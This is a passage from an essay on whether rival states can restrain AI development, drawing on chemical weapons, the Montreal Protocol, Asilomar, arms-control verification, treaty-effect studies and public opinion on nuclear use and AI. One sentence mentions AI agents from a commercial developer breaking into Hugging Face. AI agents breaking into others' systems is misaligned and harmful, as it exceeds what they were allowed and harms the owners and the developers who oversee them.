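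Eight governments declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the last declared munition, an American one in Kentucky, had been destroyed. This is a success for institutionalists, because rival powers destroyed all their declared chemical weapons and let foreign inspectors observe.

However, a state can destroy its declared stockpile and still keep chemical weapons it has not declared. In August 2013 the Syrian government attacked suburbs of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin, killing about 1,400 people by the American estimate. Under threat of American air strikes and pressure from Russia, it joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it went on using chlorine and sarin. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, years after the attacks, and Russia used its veto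 to shield Syria in the Security Council. Russia finished destroying its own declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018 the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England with a nerve agent of Soviet design, and Britain held Russia responsible.

Inspectors of AI would face the same problem with undeclared data centres. The Syrian case also suggests that even proof of a violation does little if a great power protects the violator.

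### Taboo or poor weapon?

Most armies have not used gas since the First World War, and scholars disagree about why. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain it, because states held back even when their enemies had no gas to retaliate with. The United States did not use it against Japanese troops dug into caves on the Pacific islands, and France did not use it in Algeria. Armies on both sides in the Second World War were poorly prepared for chemical warfare, but Price and Tannenwald think the lack of preparation also needs explaining. In their view, decades of legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon.

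The biologist Matthew Meselson offered a more practical explanation in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (1990). A well-fitted mask and a protective suit stop gas almost completely, whereas nothing a soldier can wear gives similar protection from high explosives. Gas caused about 3% of the casualties on the Western Front in the First World War and was never decisive. When Churchill asked in 1944 whether gas would help against the launch sites of German flying bombs, his planners replied that it was unlikely to do better than ordinary bombs. By Meselson's count, armies had used gas in only a few of roughly 200 wars since 1918, each time against forces that at first had no masks.

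The historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in *Collections*, adds that modern armies win by moving fast and that contaminated ground slows the attacker too. He doubts that morality restrained Stalin when the Germans were outside Moscow. The governments that have used gas since then, such as Iraq's and Syria's, had weaker armies, and the Syrian government used it mostly on civilians.

Meselson and Devereaux explain well why modern armies do not use gas on each other, but they explain much less about wars against guerrillas, who seldom have masks. According to an article in War on the Rocks, chemical and biological agents were quite useful in such wars, including those in Rhodesia and Syria. If so, it is strange that so few governments have tried them. In Vietnam, the United States combined the tear gas CS with conventional weapons. It could therefore deliver gas, and its enemy lacked good protection,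 but it did not go on to use lethal gas. A norm, or at least the expectation that other people would be outraged, explains why it stopped there, while military usefulness does not.

Soon after the Damascus attack, Price (2013) argued that the taboo on chemical weapons had become stronger in Syria's war, because both sides denied using gas and foreign governments reacted much more sharply than they had to Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s. He wrote that norms can survive violations, depending on how the violator justifies itself and how others respond. This argument was persuasive in 2013 but is less so after several more years of attacks and two rounds of limited air strikes that brought no lasting change in Syrian behaviour. In American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, Price himself lists power politics among the sources of the taboo, along with campaigners and a lucky run of non-use.

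The norm was most likely easy to accept because gas was a weak weapon, and the norm then restrained governments in cases where gas might have helped. A regime fighting for survival still broke it. This is rather discouraging for AI, which looks much more like the machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines of the First World War than like gas. Meselson notes that those weapons quickly became standard equipment. A taboo would be easier to establish against AI systems that their owners cannot direct, because generals have little use for a weapon that may harm their own troops. At Loos in 1915, gas released by the British drifted back over their own trenches.

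### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs.

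A country that stayed out could have benefited from everyone else's cuts and taken their customers. The protocol prevented this by barring its members from trading CFCs with non-members and from buying non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This made staying out more expensive with each country that joined. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 2 in trade for every partner that has joined. It is better off staying out if four partners have joined, but better off joining if six have. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that trade restrictions changed the game from one where each country wants to free-ride to one where each wants to do what most others do.

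Poorer countries also complained that they had done little of the damage and needed cheap refrigeration. They got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that rich countries financed to cover the additional cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined after countries agreed to the fund, which has since spent more than $4 billion.

Industry also changed its position. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it began supporting international limits. American firms had already lost the domestic spray-can market to a ban in 1978, and they preferred rules that bound their European competitors too. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify an end to production. In the middle of the month, a scientific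 panel reported clear ozone losses. Within days DuPont, which also expected to sell the substitutes, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Institutionalism explains the protocol better than its rivals. Trade rules, payments and regular meetings to tighten the limits did what Keohane thought regimes could do. Realists reply that the case was easy. CFCs had little military value, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of over $1 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the terms of the earlier game, restraint was the dominant strategy for the largest producer. Constructivists point out that governments signed in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, because a network of atmospheric scientists had persuaded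 officials to treat an unproven danger as real.

All three accounts have some truth in them, but the realist objection matters most for AI. A state that gave up CFCs lost little to its rivals because substitutes were available within a few years. No replacement for advanced AI is in sight, although narrower systems could supply some of its benefits. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to persuading third countries to join. Trager and colleagues propose the same kind of trade restriction, refusing imports that rely on uncertified AI, and it could work on a state that needs foreign chips and customers. The United States and China are too large to be pressured this way, so they would have to want the agreement first.

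### Emissions that nobody reported

The protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and by 2010 reported production of CFC-11, the type used to make insulating foam, was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, and his colleagues showed that somebody was making it again without reporting it. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012, and they calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter.

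That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then showed that 40 to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, seized illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise.

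Detecting the CFC-11 emissions did not require inspectors to enter China, because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. A training run releases nothing that would show outsiders what a data centre is computing. China also had good reason to cooperate, as the violators were small firms breaking Chinese law and no ministry wanted CFC-11 for national defence. The violations went on for about six years before Montzka's paper, but they did limited harm to an ozone layer that recovers over decades. If AI agents can produce a dangerous advance in months, detection at that speed would come too late.

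### When scientists hold back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the researchers it funded in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

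As far as anyone knows, scientists in open laboratories kept to the pause. But it lasted only about seven months, during the years when the Soviet weapons programme was taking up genetic engineering. Asilomar bound scientists who published their work and needed grants, but it could not bind a secret military institute that the participants did not suspect existed.

The rule against altering human embryos to produce children faced a harder test in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, including many in China, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such experiments a specific crime. Price thinks this kind of response to a violation keeps a norm alive, and the Chinese government responded this way even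 though it could have claimed a national first. The norm may still be weakening. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, and commercial demand could erode the norm even though He's experiment did not.

Mirror-image bacteria are a closer parallel to superintelligence, since nobody has made them and the harm might be irreversible. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants across the world. The scientists, several of whom had previously worked towards making one, thought it was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody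 try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 took up the difficult question of which earlier steps to stop, since mirror-image molecules on their own are harmless and could be used to make long-lasting drugs.

Constructivism explains these three cases best. Researchers changed what their colleagues regarded as acceptable, and for mirror life they also changed their own aims. Realists answer that no government had asked these researchers for anything it badly wanted. Institutionalists would add that nobody is checking, so compliance in unpublished research is unknown.

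The realist answer is strong for Asilomar and gene editing. For mirror life, it partly supports the case for restraint, because even a state that cares only about itself has no reason to release an organism that would kill its own people. The Soviet biological weapons programme had few scruples, but it too had reason to consider whether an agent could spread back into its own territory. Zilinskas reasons that contagious agents such as smallpox might have suited an attack on North America, across an ocean, but that a non-contagious agent would have made more sense against China, which bordered the Soviet Union.

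An AI system beyond anyone's control would harm its maker too, as mirror life would, but the two differ in their benefits. A mirror bacterium offers a country nothing that safer chemistry could not, while each step towards superintelligence earns money and may strengthen an army. The danger of mirror life is also easier to accept, because the argument rests on familiar facts about immunity. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading companies carried on. Berg's colleagues had worked mostly on public grants, with no investors to answer to and few rivals who could have made a fortune during their own pause.

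### The cases against the five premises

The entries on relative gains are the least certain, because governments rarely record how much they minded a rival's success.

| Case | Decisive advantage | Shared danger | Verifiability | Relative gains | Interests changing in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | Soviet planners hoped for a surprise; nobody gained one | Real for contagious agents | Very poor; defectors exposed the programme | Strong in Moscow | Not in Moscow |
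| **Chemical weapons** | None against protected troops | Small | Good for declared stocks, poor for hidden ones | Weak among nuclear powers | Yes, but over decades |
| **Ozone** | None | Strong but gradual | Good from outside, though slow | Weak, and payments eased them | Yes, within a few years of the ozone hole |
| **Asilomar and gene editing** | None that open researchers expected | Uncertain | Poor outside open laboratories | Weak | Yes among scientists, within months at Asilomar |
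| **Mirror life** | None plausible | Very strong | Untested | Weak | Yes among leading scientists; untested for governments |

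## Evidence from comparisons of many treaties

Some political scientists compare many agreements and failed negotiations, because someone who relies on a few famous treaties can pick the ones that suit their argument. They ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, and whether treaties change what states do after signing.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling, because two rivals could agree to keep the same balance of power at lower cost. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, can't fully explain the spending, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival look wherever it likes.

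They point out that inspectors can also learn where to attack, a problem the Baruch Plan faced too. An agreement has to let one state catch the other cheating without revealing so much that the first would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

In their model, B can arm in secret and A can reward it for holding back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward is worth 10 to B. A secret project would cost B 2 and have a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 40 before A can react, so B would gain 6 on average by cheating, before counting any loss of the reward. B loses the reward if the project succeeds and A sees the weapon, or if the project fails and A detects the attempt. If A detects half of the failed attempts, B has a 60% chance of losing the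 reward, an average loss of 6, which is just enough to deter it. If the weapon were worth 50, A would have to detect three quarters of the failed attempts. If inspections that good would also show A where to strike, B would refuse them and there would be no deal.

The model also implies, surprisingly, that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. B would arm without a deal anyway, so A loses nothing by making one as long as it learns immediately when B starts. But Coe and Vaynman assume that B can make only modest progress before A can react. If automated AI research could produce a decisive advantage within weeks, B might need to cheat on an AI treaty only once, and their result would not reassure A much.

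### Iraq, battleships and mobile missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That makes them important cases, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending resulted from the trade-off between transparency and security.

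Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

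Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked what they were making. Britain refused inspections because its military stocks had run dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing its promise of help against Germany if the French found out.

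The most encouraging case for AI is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could lose track of these missiles because they were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors to have that access to its own factories. American negotiators later devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The privacy-preserving checks that researchers propose for data centres follow the same idea, although a computation is much harder to recognise than a missile.

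The sensor was only part of the reason for the agreement, because Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. How dangerous an inspection seems therefore depends partly on who is judging it, which leaves room for a constructivist explanation. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

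Other analysts doubt that verification is the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two governments have to be open to a deal before it matters whether they could enforce one. A more sceptical paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states are unlikely to limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also criticises Washington for seldom acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If violations usually go unpunished, better inspections would achieve little, because Coe and Vaynman's model relies on A punishing the cheating it finds.

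### The dead zone for arms control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why inspections are more intrusive for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, an inspector checking one weapon may also learn about many others and about commercial secrets.

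They classified 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | 16 cases, such as warships. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. |
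| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. This is the "dead zone". |

In the dead zone, inspectors have to look closely to detect a violation, and looking closely reveals too much. Nuclear technology also requires close inspection, but that doesn't reveal too much. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants, but raised no wider military concern.

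Space technology provides the best evidence because it moved into the dead zone over time. When governments agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s space technology was in the dead zone, because armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, but poor relations cannot fully explain the failures, since the two governments signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987.

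Five cases are not many, and one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, did produce an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their prediction because nobody could verify compliance. That is a fair judgement of the convention, but it makes their prediction harder to refute. They also chose the categories and sorted the technologies themselves.

### Does AI belong there?

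AI is not one of the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies, such as electricity and microprocessors, that mainly improve other weapons. They place AI in the dead zone by extending their theory to it. They expect military and civilian AI to differ only deep inside the software, where inspectors would also find military and commercial secrets. In their chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail because AI lacks the isolation that made nuclear inspections tolerable.

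This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans military AI but permits civilian AI. It is weaker against MIRI's proposed halt, which would apply the same limits to both, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option in a footnote. Between the wars, the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have done enormous damage to their economies. A halt to advanced AI would also be expensive, and inspectors might still see secrets while measuring a training run.

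Governments can make the trade-off less severe by choosing what to limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs, because the plants that make it are large, few and slow. By the same reasoning, inspectors could check large training runs more easily than what people later do with the models. Keeping other secrets out of the buildings that inspectors visit would also help. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

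In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe suggested another option, regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They acknowledged that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such a response may be acceptable for a cyberattack, but it would come too late for loss of control, as it would under a norm that restricts only use.

### How an AI cartel would work

Their newer proposal would try to move AI-enabled weapons out of the dead zone. The line between military and civilian technology depends partly on policy. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the 1970s, both superpowers had put missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made missiles easier to count, although neither superpower did it to help arms control.

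Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel of leading states and companies would create such differences deliberately. Its members would develop military AI systems on separate networks, use distinct hardware for them, and embed cryptographic watermarks in them. They would also require these systems to explain their decisions in a form people can check. Auditors would verify compliance, and members would supply military AI only to allies that follow the rules.

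They think a cartel suits AI better than control by one or two powers, because too many states and firms have the technology. Companies might join for commercial reasons, much as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to avoid losses of up to $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI and could require their suppliers to comply.

The watermark can prove that a marked system is military, but an unmarked system could be either civilian or a military system that a state is hiding. To tell which, auditors would need the kind of access that states will refuse if the dead zone argument is right. The cartel would work better where the difference between military and civilian systems is physical, as it was with missile silos.

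Even a successful cartel would do little about loss of control, because its watermarks would be optional for civilian systems and civilian AI could remain a black box. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a commercial developer. A company could follow every cartel rule while training a system it could not stop. The cartel's members could also adopt safety rules for civilian AI, but they would then need to inspect the commercial models that the proposal was designed to leave alone.

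The cartel makes more sense as protection against war. If A could see which of B's systems were military, it would have less reason to treat every new data centre as a threat. But Vaynman and Volpe assume that being first to AGI would not give a state a massive advantage, and they accept that if it did, cheating might be too tempting for any agreement to work. Their proposal therefore offers little to a government that expects such an advantage.

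### The trouble with counting compliance

Most states keep most of their treaties, but this may be weaker evidence for institutionalism than it seems. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires a large change gives its members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger punishments.

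Suppose 10 countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons. The other 90 join a treaty against them, and the 10 stay out and build them. Comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look perfectly effective, even though it changed no country's behavior. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the countries that chose to join already differed from those that did not.

The problem is severe for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and were then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In a third group, a new government regretted its predecessor's decision to join but feared the reaction if it left.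 The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but every member has reason to claim that it belongs to the first.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection by matching. They used countries' measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each was to ratify the treaty in a given year, and compared members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood. A country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would start a programme, compared with 11% of the members.

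This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT works, and it favours the institutionalists. Still, matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and governments that want the bomb try to hide their intentions. Members also have more reason than non-members to keep a weapons programme secret, so the data may miss some members' programmes. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured differences between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS accepts the study as the most credible estimate so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, since nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random.

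Some treaties show no notable effect even after researchers correct for selection. PoliSciData summarises a study that used a similar method on three human rights treaties. The study found that the convention on women's rights improved how governments treated women, but that the convention against torture and the covenant on civil and political rights had no notable effect.

### Which treaties achieve their aims?

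The broadest study, published in 2022, is much less favourable to treaties. Steven Hoffman, who led it, writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

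Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. On average, treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no measurable effect. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help outside trade and finance. Oversight, complaint procedures and transparency rules made no detectable difference.

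This is awkward for institutionalists who expect information to account for much of a treaty's effect. They could reply that information makes punishment possible, so a treaty with inspectors and no penalties was never a fair test. The result on enforcement fits what Downs and his co-authors predicted. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for the review, already included a comparison by enforcement, so the result is also unlikely to be a chance pattern that the team noticed afterwards.

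Selection could still explain part of it, because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep. If so, adding the same penalties to an AI treaty could lead fewer states to sign. The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them from the date of signing than from later legal stages. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave, as constructivists would expect. But governments may also sign after they have already decided to change.

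The averages are also a better guide to whether researchers could detect an effect than to how much good a treaty did. To combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides the estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect in a very large sample can therefore score as high as a large effect in a small one.

### What an average can tell about AI

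The review covered only treaties with more than two members, so it leaves out the bilateral missile agreements between the superpowers, the closest models for a deal between the United States and China. An average for environmental treaties also obscures the success of the Montreal Protocol, which had trade restrictions to enforce it. Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries do better, perhaps because a larger group has to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This gives some support for starting with the few countries that lead in AI.

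Given these averages, a government that proposes an AI treaty without penalties should explain why the treaty would do better than most security treaties have. However, the averages cannot show how two leading powers would behave if each thought that cheating might give it a decisive advantage, because none of the treaties studied involved that situation.

A treaty can also succeed by the usual standard and still be too weak for AI. Suppose ten countries could each build superintelligence, and under a treaty each had a 1.14% chance of trying in any given year, the rate Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for the NPT. If the countries decided independently, the chance that at least one would try within ten years would be about 68%. The NPT can survive an occasional violation because starting a nuclear programme does not itself kill anyone and other states usually have years to respond. If building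 superintelligence is itself dangerous, other states may not have time to respond.

Downs and his co-authors' argument may also help in judging an AI agreement when it is signed. If the United States and China quickly accept an agreement without penalties, it probably requires little beyond what they already planned to do. For example, they would give up almost nothing by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. A limit on training runs would be a major sacrifice for both, so each would need to believe that the other would notice and punish a violation.

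## Evidence from surveys, experiments and simulated crises

Surveys, experiments and simulated crises can help explain why governments hold back, which is rarely clear from history. Most participants in these studies are members of the public, some are officials, and others are only playing officials, so a finding about one group is weak evidence about the others.

### Would Americans support a nuclear strike?

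Tannenwald inferred the nuclear taboo from what American officials said and did. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) looked for it among the public by asking Americans about an attack on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. They varied how well a conventional strike would work compared with a nuclear one. People became much more willing to use a nuclear weapon when it would work better. If they had hardly considered breaking the norm, as "taboo" implies, the difference in effectiveness should have mattered very little.

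Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested a harder case, modelled on President Truman's decision in 1945. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and the United States went to war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, probably losing another 20,000 of them, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Depending on the version, the bombing would be a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that killed 2 million, or a conventional strike that killed 100,000.

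About 60% of respondents would have approved of killing 2 million Iranians, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) explains that respondents preferred either of the smaller strikes to an invasion, but preferred an invasion to killing 2 million. Some of them would therefore have backed a president who ordered a strike they would not have chosen themselves. This counts against the constructivist view, because fear of public outrage is one of the ways a norm is supposed to restrain leaders who don't share it.

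In another version, the president could also end the war with a deal that let Iran's supreme leader keep his spiritual role but not his political power, and spared him prosecution. Of the respondents offered this choice, 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% still preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Part of the support for nuclear use had come from the lack of a third option. Much of the remaining support seems to reflect a wish for revenge, and most supporters of a strike said that the Iranian people shared the blame for the attack.

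In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in autumn 2024 with 2,957 paid American volunteers, roughly half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the story gave no number to half when it put 40,000 troops at risk. For a strike that killed 2 million, the share rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. These figures are lower than the 60% in the earlier study, but they measure preference instead of approval and come from a different kind of sample, so they are not good evidence that Americans have become more restrained.

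Unless at least 8,000 troops were at risk, it made little difference to respondents whether the strike killed 100,000 people or 2 million. Slovic and his colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, in which feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of dead. This could matter a great deal for AI, because in the race models a state's choice depends on how much worse than defeat it considers a catastrophe. People who hardly feel the difference between 100,000 and 2 million deaths may also underrate the difference between losing to China and extinction. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were judging the deaths of foreigners, and extinction would include their own deaths.

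Other countries show a similar pattern. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In each country, a majority or close to it would support using nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing and the British the least. In later experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack. None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear retaliation.

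Survey respondents can support a nuclear strike without facing any consequences, and Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that researchers have relied on fictitious stories without real political stakes. The same public also answers other questions very differently. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, cite a survey in which 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons by treaty. In their own survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, respondents commonly supported both deterrence and disarmament. And in every version of the scenario that Slovic and his colleagues used, at least half the respondents chose to continue the ground war. Together, the surveys suggest that most people dislike nuclear weapons, but that this dislike is much weaker than a taboo because many will set it aside to save their own soldiers.

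### How officials behaved in wargames

The people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may be more careful than the public. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examined the records of 26 American wargames from 1958 to 1972, in which senior officials and officers acted out international crises. The players chose not to launch nuclear attacks. In one game, the organisers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious.

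Pauly also recorded the reasons players gave. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that fear of retaliation came up in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in nine and worries about reputation in eight. Ethical objections came up in only three, always alongside other reasons. Ludvik disputes about a quarter of Pauly's classifications and complains that the scenario descriptions are too short to show whether restraint was surprising. For example, a game about unrest in Poland may have given players no reason to use nuclear weapons.

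The wargames therefore support the claim that officials are more restrained than the public, but they offer little evidence of a moral taboo. Constructivists can point to the worries about reputation, since an official who expects to be condemned for using the bomb must think others hold the norm. Those worries fit Paul's tradition of non-use better than Tannenwald's taboo. The games ended in 1972, before the decades in which she thinks officials stopped considering nuclear weapons at all.

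For AI strategy, these studies are mainly relevant to whether state interests can change in time. They suggest that a norm against building superintelligence could restrain officials who expected to gain little from building it, but that the norm would be fragile if those officials thought it was causing deaths on their own side. The studies can't show how quickly such a norm could form, or whether fear of condemnation would restrain a government that expected to keep its project secret.

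### Slow down or stay ahead of China?

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

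The way pollsters group answers can also make the public seem keen on the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 people in June, only 43% called it extremely or very important. The two results are compatible because RAND's figure includes people who chose a lukewarm six, and only 37% chose ten.

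Polls that make people choose between caution and speed are more informative, but their wording matters even more. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten favoured advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option had no stated drawback. Change Research's April 2026 survey did state one, and a majority of voters still wanted stricter rules even if America might lose its lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But a Politico poll in September found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

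So support for caution seems to shrink as it becomes clearer what it would require giving up, though differences between the samples could explain some of this. The polls also don't specify what falling behind would mean. Someone might accept China having slightly better chatbots but not a decisive advantage, so these answers are a poor measure of how much people care about relative gains.

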